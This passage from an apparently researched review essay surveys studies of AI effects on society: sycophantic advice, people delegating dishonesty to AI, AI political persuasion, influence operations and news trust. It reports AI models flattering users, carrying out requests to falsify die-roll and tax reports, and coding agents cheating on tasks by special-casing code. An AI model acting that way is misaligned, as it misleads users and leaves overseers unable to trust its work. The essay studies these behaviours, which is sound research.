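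Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum. They read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds of messages.

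| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The preprint had only the first and last of these. The final text adds the middle one and leaves the other two results unchanged.

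The percentages refer to ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, so they do not mean that 10 per cent fewer people apologised. In the live chats, users were about half a point less willing to mend the quarrel when the AI took their side. A friendlier tone made no clear difference. Neither did believing that a person had written the reply, so labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not protect people much.

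The messages to the other person come closest to a measure of behaviour. In them, 75 per cent of participants who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the flattering one. The gap is large, but writing an apology in a study is easier than making one in person. The experiments ended there, so they do not show whether anyone later made up with a friend or partner.

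The study compared the flattering AI with one that disapproved of the user, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, using a second step to remove any approving language from its replies. In a test with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so both findings can be true. But flattery alone may do less harm than Cheng's figures suggest.

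Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned a different comparison in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng doubted that highly rated online comments show how people respond to each other in real life (recounted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). People flatter each other too, and an AI that disagreed more often might seem less sympathetic and put users off.

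In their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is ideal. They chose judgements by outsiders because many users treat AI as a neutral outside opinion, and they got similar results with paid online workers. It is still unclear whether friends would be more or less critical than strangers. The answer affects how much sycophantic AI changes society, because a chatbot may change very little if it replaces a loyal friend who always takes one's side.

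### Why training can reward flattery

Companies improve chatbots partly by adjusting them to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Training on such ratings can therefore make a model more flattering by accident, as with the thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined. The company then has little commercial reason to undo the change.

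People seem to dislike some kinds of flattery from AI. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people thought well of AI that was excited about what they said, but not of AI that was obsequious. Training on ratings could therefore remove the crude flattery that people notice and leave the kind they enjoy.

Giving users a choice may not help either. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but they felt it understood them best.

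### Three weeks of advice

The effect of a few minutes with a chatbot may not last, and months of use may have a larger effect, so Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do damage.

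By the end, people who used the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

The two groups still spent about the same amount of time with other people, felt equally well understood by them, and did not differ in intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. These results are evidence against a rapid loss of prosocial behaviour, especially since the topics were ones where flattery could easily do harm. However, the main measures did not include apologies, honesty or helping others, and three weeks is short compared with years of use.

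The flattering AI also gave more self-centred advice than the others, and users were more inclined to act on it. If they followed such advice for years, their relationships might suffer in ways that would not show up in a three-week study.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

AI can also make dishonesty easier by carrying out the dishonest act itself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls in private, reported each one, and earned the reported number in cents. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

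In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to have a machine do it:

| Method | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

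Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people not liking to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out what to report, without explicitly ordering a lie as they would by writing "if the die shows 1, report 6". Some participants may not have seen a middle setting as a request to lie, but real instructions to software are often just as vague.

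In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. Among those who did, honesty fell by about as much as before. Only about half delegated, whichever method they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but participants apparently did not seek out the easiest way to cheat.

Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die game, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Participants did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of people. But GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of requests for full cheating, while human helpers carried out 42 per cent, even though they earned a bonus for following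 instructions. In a game about evading tax, GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent of such requests and human helpers 26 per cent.

AI could therefore increase cheating without making anyone less honest. Participants reported that about 15 per cent of their instructions asked for full cheating. At that rate, 1,000 instructions would include about 150 such requests. Human helpers would carry out about 63 of them and GPT-4 about 140. An accountant who refuses to falsify a tax return provides a small safeguard against fraud, which is lost if the client uses software that never refuses.

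Warning the models reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. A message at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade false reports of the die roll worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such specific warnings are hard to apply widely, because someone would have to foresee each form of cheating and write a rule against it.

### Newer models

The models in these tests (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and there seems to be no direct retest with current ones. More recent studies cover the related question of whether AI agents cheat at their own work.

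*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on coding tasks, 60 times each. The models cheated in 64 per cent of attempts, nearly always by adding a special case to the code. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80 per cent of its attempts, but Claude Opus 5, released a month later, did so in only 1.7 per cent. GPT-5.5, released in April, cheated every time, and the three Claude 5.5 models never did.

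*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar split when agents worked in teams. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. Some models followed a teammate's example. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78 per cent of the time when the teammate was silent, 45 per cent when it was honest and 98 per cent when it was dishonest.

These results suggest that companies can largely train this kind of cheating out of a model, and that some companies have not yet done so. A model that never cheats on its own might still cheat when a user asks it to, so these tests cannot replace a repeat of the die-roll study. In line with one of the older findings, *CheatBench* (2026) reports that adding "Don't cheat!" to a task often reduced cheating by current agents but did not reliably prevent it.

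### Playing against someone else's AI

People may also treat each other differently when an AI makes decisions for one of them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,905 people played five two-player games for money. In some rounds ChatGPT made the other player's decision, but that player still received the winnings or bore the loss.

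One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. In the Stag Hunt, a player earns the most by cooperating if the partner cooperates too, but cooperating is risky because the partner may not. In the Trust Game, one player must rely on the other to return a favour.

| What the player did | When the partner decided | When ChatGPT decided for the partner |
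|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Trusted the partner in the Trust Game | 74% | 62% |

The players expected AI to be less cooperative and trustworthy than people, and they worried less about treating the partner equally. The results were the same when ChatGPT's choices reflected the partner's stated personality, such as a preference for fairness over efficiency.

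When players could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did when they knew it was a person, even though they suspected that many partners were using AI. Partners delegated about 40 per cent of decisions to ChatGPT, and slightly more when they could do so secretly.

This is a problem for rules that require people to disclose their use of AI, because disclosure, though honest, made the other player less cooperative in these games. Secrecy avoided that loss, but it might do more damage if people later discovered it. The experiment did not test that, or whether playing against AI makes people less cooperative with other people afterwards. The slow route requires a lasting decline in prosocial behaviour, which would probably involve such a spillover.

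### Volunteers who stop

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Activity there has fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This does not show that programmers have become less generous, because many now ask a chatbot instead, which leaves fewer questions to answer. But the site gave people a place to practise helping strangers, and anyone could read its answers, whereas a chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked.

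The closure of decomp.dev is a more complicated case. The site tracked volunteers' efforts to reconstruct the source code of video games from the finished programs. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported on 15 October that AI now easily does this work, which used to be extremely difficult and slow. This seems similar to what happened at Stack Overflow, where AI made volunteers less necessary.

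The site's creator gave a different reason. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, people were misusing the volunteers' openly shared work, particularly with AI, and this had broken the community side of the projects. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also quotes a complaint about "bad actors". Such misuse is closer to the free riding in the public goods game.

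The site that closed was a public index whose progress bars had encouraged contributors. The projects do not depend on it, though *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some communities have given up altogether. The volunteers may also have found other things to do. To tell whether AI reduces volunteering overall, researchers would have to follow people as well as websites, because someone who stops answering programming questions may spend the time coaching a football team or asking a chatbot for help with a hobby.

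### Sixty years of cooperation games

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that people all over the world are prone to the illusion that others are becoming less moral. The belief is old, and they quote the Roman historian Livy, who complained of "the process of our moral decline" more than 2,000 years ago.

Yi Liu, Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues surveyed 628 Americans and 449 Chinese adults in a study published in March 2026. About 65 per cent of the Americans and 62 per cent of the Chinese said that people had become less considerate, helpful or cooperative over sixty years, Silicon Canals reports. The participants were also offered a bonus for accurately estimating how many people would have cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma in different years, and on average they thought cooperation had fallen.

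In actual games, cooperation among strangers has risen rather than fallen in both the United States and China. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues) combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with over 63,000 participants according to VU Amsterdam. It found that cooperation rose slightly, although Americans' trust in one another fell over much of the same period. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found an increase across 254 studies between 1999 and 2019, and lists the spread of the internet among the social changes that may help to explain it.

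Most of the American participants in these studies were students, and how people play a game for small sums may be a poor guide to how they treat their neighbours. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show any effect AI has had since then.

Television, personal computers and the early years of social media all spread without an overall fall in cooperation in experimental games played by Americans, so a new medium does not necessarily reduce cooperation. The feeling that people have become ruder or less honest since chatbots appeared is poor evidence that they have, because most people would probably feel that way anyway. But the belief itself can do harm, because many people cooperate only if they expect others to.

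### From the laboratory to a whole society

For a laboratory effect to matter on the scale of a society, it must either reach a great many people or spread from those it reaches to others. Suppose that one adult in ten discusses quarrels with a flattering chatbot, and that each of them then apologises 10 per cent less often. If nobody else reacts, the total number of apologies falls by only 1 per cent. (One in ten is roughly the share of American adults who use chatbots for emotional support. The rest is invented, since Cheng and colleagues measured ratings and not the number of apologies.)

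Other people would probably react to a fall in apologies, since someone who never receives one may be slower to offer one. As in the feedback loops that Bales describes, the total fall then depends on how much each round adds. An initial fall of 1 per cent would grow to 2 per cent if each round were half the size of the one before, and to 10 per cent if each were nine-tenths the size. Nobody has measured this ratio for apologies, and it matters more than the size of the original effect.

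Friends and relatives can counter the effect by telling people that they were wrong, but only if people still talk to them about their quarrels. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an AI. Those whose AI flattered them felt less need to discuss it further with a friend, partner or relative, and expected doing so to take more effort. Both effects were small, and people in the three-week study did not spend less time with others.

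Delegating to AI could spread dishonesty more directly, because nobody's character has to change. If AI agents file tax returns, write product reviews and negotiate prices, how readily they lie affects everyone who deals with them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people delegate more, because designers build AI systems to please their users. That prediction assumes the systems will remain compliant, but the latest Claude models' record on coding tasks suggests that companies can change at least some of their systems' behaviour.

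Even well-behaved AI could change the mix of people in a population. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them. Each person's preferences stay the same, but the agents alter which kinds of people do well, so the mix changes over time. The model describes a possibility and does not show that this is happening.

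Nobody appears to have shown that AI has made a whole society less honest or cooperative. To show this, researchers would have to measure behaviour outside games for years, for example by counting returned wallets or hours of volunteering, and compare places where AI spread early with similar places where it spread late. They would also have to include people who never use chatbots, because an effect that spreads from person to person would reach them too.

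The comparison between places is essential because cooperation can decline without AI. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. The borrowers took out loans in groups, and if a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Despite this strong incentive, cooperation declined. A researcher who had introduced a chatbot at the start and looked only at the repayment records might have attributed the decline to the chatbot.

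## Does AI damage shared facts and public trust?

People who are willing to cooperate still have to agree roughly on what is going on. A town with a polluted well has to learn of the problem, believe the test results and decide to close the well. AI could interfere in three ways:

- *Persuasion.* It convinces residents of a falsehood, such as that the water is safe.
- *Doubt.* Residents dismiss the true results because anyone could have faked them.
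- *Private sources.* Each resident asks a chatbot and gets a different answer, which nobody else sees.

The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, shows how persuasion and doubt could affect a vote. Suppose 101 residents vote on closing the well, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of choosing correctly. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If false claims lower each person's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time. If people distrust all the evidence and guess, the majority will be right half the time.

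Private sources do a different kind of damage, by making it harder for residents to discuss the well before they vote and to correct errors afterwards. Separate sources are an advantage in the theorem, since people who all read the same newspaper may all make the same mistake. But a rival or a reader can point out a newspaper's mistake in public, while a chatbot's mistake may reach only one person, who has no reason to suspect it. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that voters can follow the better argument only if they have reliable information about many positions.

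### Conversations that change minds

Persuasion is the easiest of the three to test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

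Conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points further than no persuasive conversation did. The shift was 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when they told the models to focus on facts and evidence. A chat with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the chat's effect remained a month later.

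In these experiments, giving a model information about the participant added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect on average, though many people fear that AI will manipulate voters by tailoring arguments to each of them. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a larger gain, of about 1.6 points. Extra training aimed at persuasion could add more still. It raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, so safeguards at the biggest companies would not stop a determined campaign.

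The most persuasive models were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI system rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by about 16 points. It made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. This amounts to six or seven false or misleading claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

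The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims probably runs out of good ones and resorts to false ones. So a campaign gains little by telling its chatbot to lie, but even a campaign that wants to be honest could misinform people.

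*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested similar conversations during real election campaigns. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video adverts, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

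Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers told all the models to be truthful. Two campaigns could therefore use the same chatbot in good faith and mislead voters to different degrees. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to an actual campaign.

A smaller study had seemed to show that personal information makes AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged short online debates for 900 people against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent knew details such as the participant's age, education and politics. The odds that participants would move towards their opponent's side were 81.2 per cent higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a person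 without them. If the chance were 50 per cent against that person, it would be 64 per cent against GPT-4.

GPT-4 without personal details had no statistically significant advantage over people. The difference between GPT-4 with and without those details could also be due to chance (*P* = 0.07), according to Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026). The original paper had reported that difference as significant because of a calculation error. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personalisation may help a little, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its reputation suggests.

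### AI against champion debaters

This would change politics little if a good human campaigner could do the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore tested AI against increasingly skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, could prepare for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

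| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

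The AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate test, it raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so it can affect donations as well as opinions. All these contests took place in writing, however, and canvassers may have advantages in person that they lose in text.

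*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested whether chatbots can convince people of falsehoods, which is different from changing their views on taxation. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safety training was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the standard version did almost as well. But a model instructed to use only true claims was much worse at promoting conspiracies. Accuracy requirements could therefore help, at least where a company wants to impose them.

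The main limitation of these experiments is that researchers recruited and paid the participants. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to get voters to talk to the machine, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with one.

### Influence campaigns so far

Real campaigns have mostly used cruder methods. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, as many as 25,000 voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for a rival candidate, had commissioned the call. Journalists and officials exposed the fake within days, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined Kramer $6 million. Biden won the primary easily, but nobody knows how many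 people stayed home because of the call.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts of two covert operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operation ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

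In one case, the operators said they had posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Peruvian and Polish newspapers ran matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI does not trust their claims of success.

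The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rates such operations from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads beyond the operators' own accounts. It gave the Russian operation a 5, the first it had given, while the Iranian articles got a 4 and the comments a 2. In May 2024 none of five operations had scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). But reach has not grown steadily. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres that hardly spread.

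AI was most useful to these operators for office work. People hired in good faith did most of the research centre's work, and editors decided to publish the Iranian articles. The mass-produced comments, where AI ought to have the greatest advantage, fared worst. OpenAI thinks both operations closely resembled those from before AI, but its figures cover only campaigns that used its models and that it caught. The ratings also measure how far a claim spread, not how many people believed it.

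### What election studies have found

Studies of the 2024 elections found plenty of AI-made material but no measurable effect on results. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 27 viral cases during the British, French and European Parliament elections and saw no sign that they had changed an outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year. Half had no deceptive intent, and most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

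These findings rule out a dramatic effect, but a small one would be almost impossible to detect. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of about six million. If 2 per cent of those voters had talked to a campaign's chatbot, and it had changed 3 per cent of their votes, 3,600 votes would have changed. That would have been enough to reverse the result, but it is only 0.06 per cent of the total, which is too small for any opinion poll to detect.

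In a paper published in *Science* in January 2026, 22 researchers warn that future campaigns may use "swarms" of AI personas controlled by a single operator. Each persona would have its own memory and a consistent personality. The personas would pursue a common goal while varying what they write and adapting their tactics to people's responses. According to the preprint *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), such swarms could imitate human social behaviour closely enough to manipulate whole populations.

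The greater danger is that hundreds of personas would seem to agree, not that one would win an argument. People often judge what is normal or true by what others appear to think, so a swarm could create a false impression of consensus. This is a forecast, and the researchers call the eventual impact "not predetermined". Most posts by unknown accounts attract no attention, which is why the Iranian comments failed, and a swarm would face the same obstacle. It could supply its own likes and replies, but platforms already look for accounts that do this.

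### Doubting what is true

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. Once people know that AI can fabricate a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. Legal scholars call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally in Detroit, although thousands of people had been there.

In five experiments with over 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation won back some support. The same excuse did not work against video, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was common, so it may work better against video today.

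Indiscriminate doubt can leave people worse informed. Suppose a reader sees 100 news stories, 90 of them true, and believes 80 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the false ones. The reader is wrong about 22 stories, having rejected 18 true ones and accepted 4 false ones. If warnings about deepfakes then make the reader 20 percentage points less likely to believe each story, true or false, the reader accepts only 2 false stories but rejects 36 true ones, and is wrong about 38. Whether doubt helps depends on how well readers can tell true stories from false ones, and on how common false ones are.

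Trust in news has fallen to its lowest level since measurement began in 2015, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette gives the figure as 37 per cent. Earlier editions of the report put it at 44 per cent in 2021 and 40 per cent in 2023, 2024 and 2025. More than half of the decline since 2021 came before many people had used a chatbot, and trust then held steady during the first two years of rapid adoption. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but the timing gives little reason to think it is the main cause of the overall decline.

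People seem wary of AI in journalism itself. In another survey by the institute, covering nine countries, only 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). Such attitudes have hardly changed since 2024, according to fg-zettelkasten's summary of the *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Being wary of AI-made news is different from doubting true reports, but the wariness could spread to accurate stories if newspapers use AI more and say so.

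### A separate source for each person

People are quickly turning to private sources, according to the same nine-country survey. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of respondents in 2026 had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent in 2025 and 11 per cent in 2024. AI-written answers in search engines also reach people who never open a chatbot, and 57 per cent of respondents had seen such answers in 2026. Use for news is still low, though it rose from 3 to 9 per cent in the six countries with data for all three years.

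Three-quarters of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, although only 21 per cent gave greater reliability as a reason for using it, while 64 per cent mentioned speed and ease. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4 per cent of people who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the original sources. People who use AI for information also say they use search engines and news sites less.

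Chatbot users may still be learning the same facts, because a handful of companies provide most of the chatbots. A million people who ask one of them when an election takes place should get the same date. Chatbots might even give people more facts in common than their social media feeds do. The Decoder mentions that chatbots could splinter public debate by confirming what each user believes, or could expose people to a wider range of views. Sycophancy makes splintering more likely on personal and political questions, where a chatbot has more room to agree with the user.

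The surveys show that the habit is spreading and that few users would notice if their answers diverged. They did not compare the answers that people with different politics receive to the same questions, or what those people then come to believe. Researchers would need both comparisons to settle the question.

### Using AI to correct and mediate

AI can persuade people out of false beliefs as well as into them. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. Earlier attempts to argue people out of such beliefs had mostly failed, perhaps because few people know the details of someone else's theory well enough to answer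 them.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, found that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when the events are still developing. These theories are harder to answer than old ones, because investigators haven't had years to collect evidence against them. Reducing belief early matters for public decisions, since rumours often do the most damage in the first few days of a crisis.

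Such corrections depend on people seeing the AI as fair. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct Americans' misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when participants had been led to think it was politically biased. A politician might therefore be able to protect a false claim by accusing the chatbot of taking sides, without refuting it. If each party ends up with its own trusted chatbot, private sources could also become a bigger problem.

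Automated fact-checking has a weaker record. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT correctly identified most false headlines, but that seeing its verdicts did not make Americans better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. The model they tested is now several generations old, and current ones make fewer such mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2026 that people on social media now often ask a chatbot to settle political disputes. Other users can read those answers, unlike the answers in an ordinary chat.

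AI can also help people who disagree talk to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested rewordings to one person in a divisive online conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, though neither changed their position on the issue.

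Google DeepMind tested its AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", in a 2024 study with more than 5,000 British participants. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a divisive question. The AI drafted a statement that the group might accept, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The more recent *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* proposes using AI to help voters compare candidates, with written instructions to limit the model's errors and bias.

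Studies of these tools share a weakness with the persuasion experiments because people took part at the researchers' request. A conspiracy theorist has little reason to seek out a machine that will disagree, and a party that profits from division has little reason to pay for a mediator. People who want to mislead the public have money and a motive, so the uses of AI that reach the most people may not be the ones that worked best in experiments.

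### Which mechanism has the best evidence

Of the ways AI might damage shared facts and public trust, persuasion clearly has the strongest evidence. Several large experiments have found that a short conversation with AI can change people's minds, and that part of the change lasts for weeks. The evidence that AI favours falsehood is weaker, because AI can argue people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them, and no one has found an election that AI decided.

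The evidence that AI makes people doubt true information is weaker. False claims that something is fake can persuade people, but trust in news was falling before chatbots arrived, and nobody has separated AI's contribution from other causes. People's habits around private sources have clearly changed, but the harm from this is largely conjecture.

That ranking partly reflects how easy each mechanism is to study. A researcher can measure persuasion in nine minutes, whereas a loss of common ground is a slow harm, and Li and colleagues point out that slow harms are harder to measure. Persuasion is also the mechanism that opponents can contest most directly, by deploying their own persuasive chatbot. A better argument will not help much if voters no longer believe any evidence or never see the same evidence.

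## Can courts, agencies and journals cope with AI-made volume?

Even when people agree on the facts, an official, judge or editor usually has to read their submissions before anything happens. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an institution as a loop with three stages. The institution takes in information such as votes, complaints and lawsuits, turns it into decisions, and reports those decisions back in a form that people can understand and challenge. These reports affect what people send in next.

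They list seven ways in which AI could damage the loop:

- *Belief homogenisation*: many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate draws on a narrower range of ideas.
- *Belief reinforcement*: assistants that remember and flatter their users harden the views each user already holds.
- *Congested bureaucracy*: people send in more than officials can read.
- *Epistemic flood*: plausible content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check and correct.
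- *Unauditable authority*: nobody can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about, so nobody can properly challenge it.
- *Normative centralisation*: governments that buy AI systems also import the values that the developers built into them.
- *Power concentration*: institutions come to need citizens less and AI providers more, as in gradual disempowerment.

Congestion, flooding and unauditable decisions have the most direct bearing on whether institutions can keep doing their jobs.

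### What effort used to do

Writing to a government office used to take an evening. That effort limited how many letters arrived and indicated how much the writers cared. An official who received 50 long, well-argued letters about a bus route could assume that the route mattered to 50 people.

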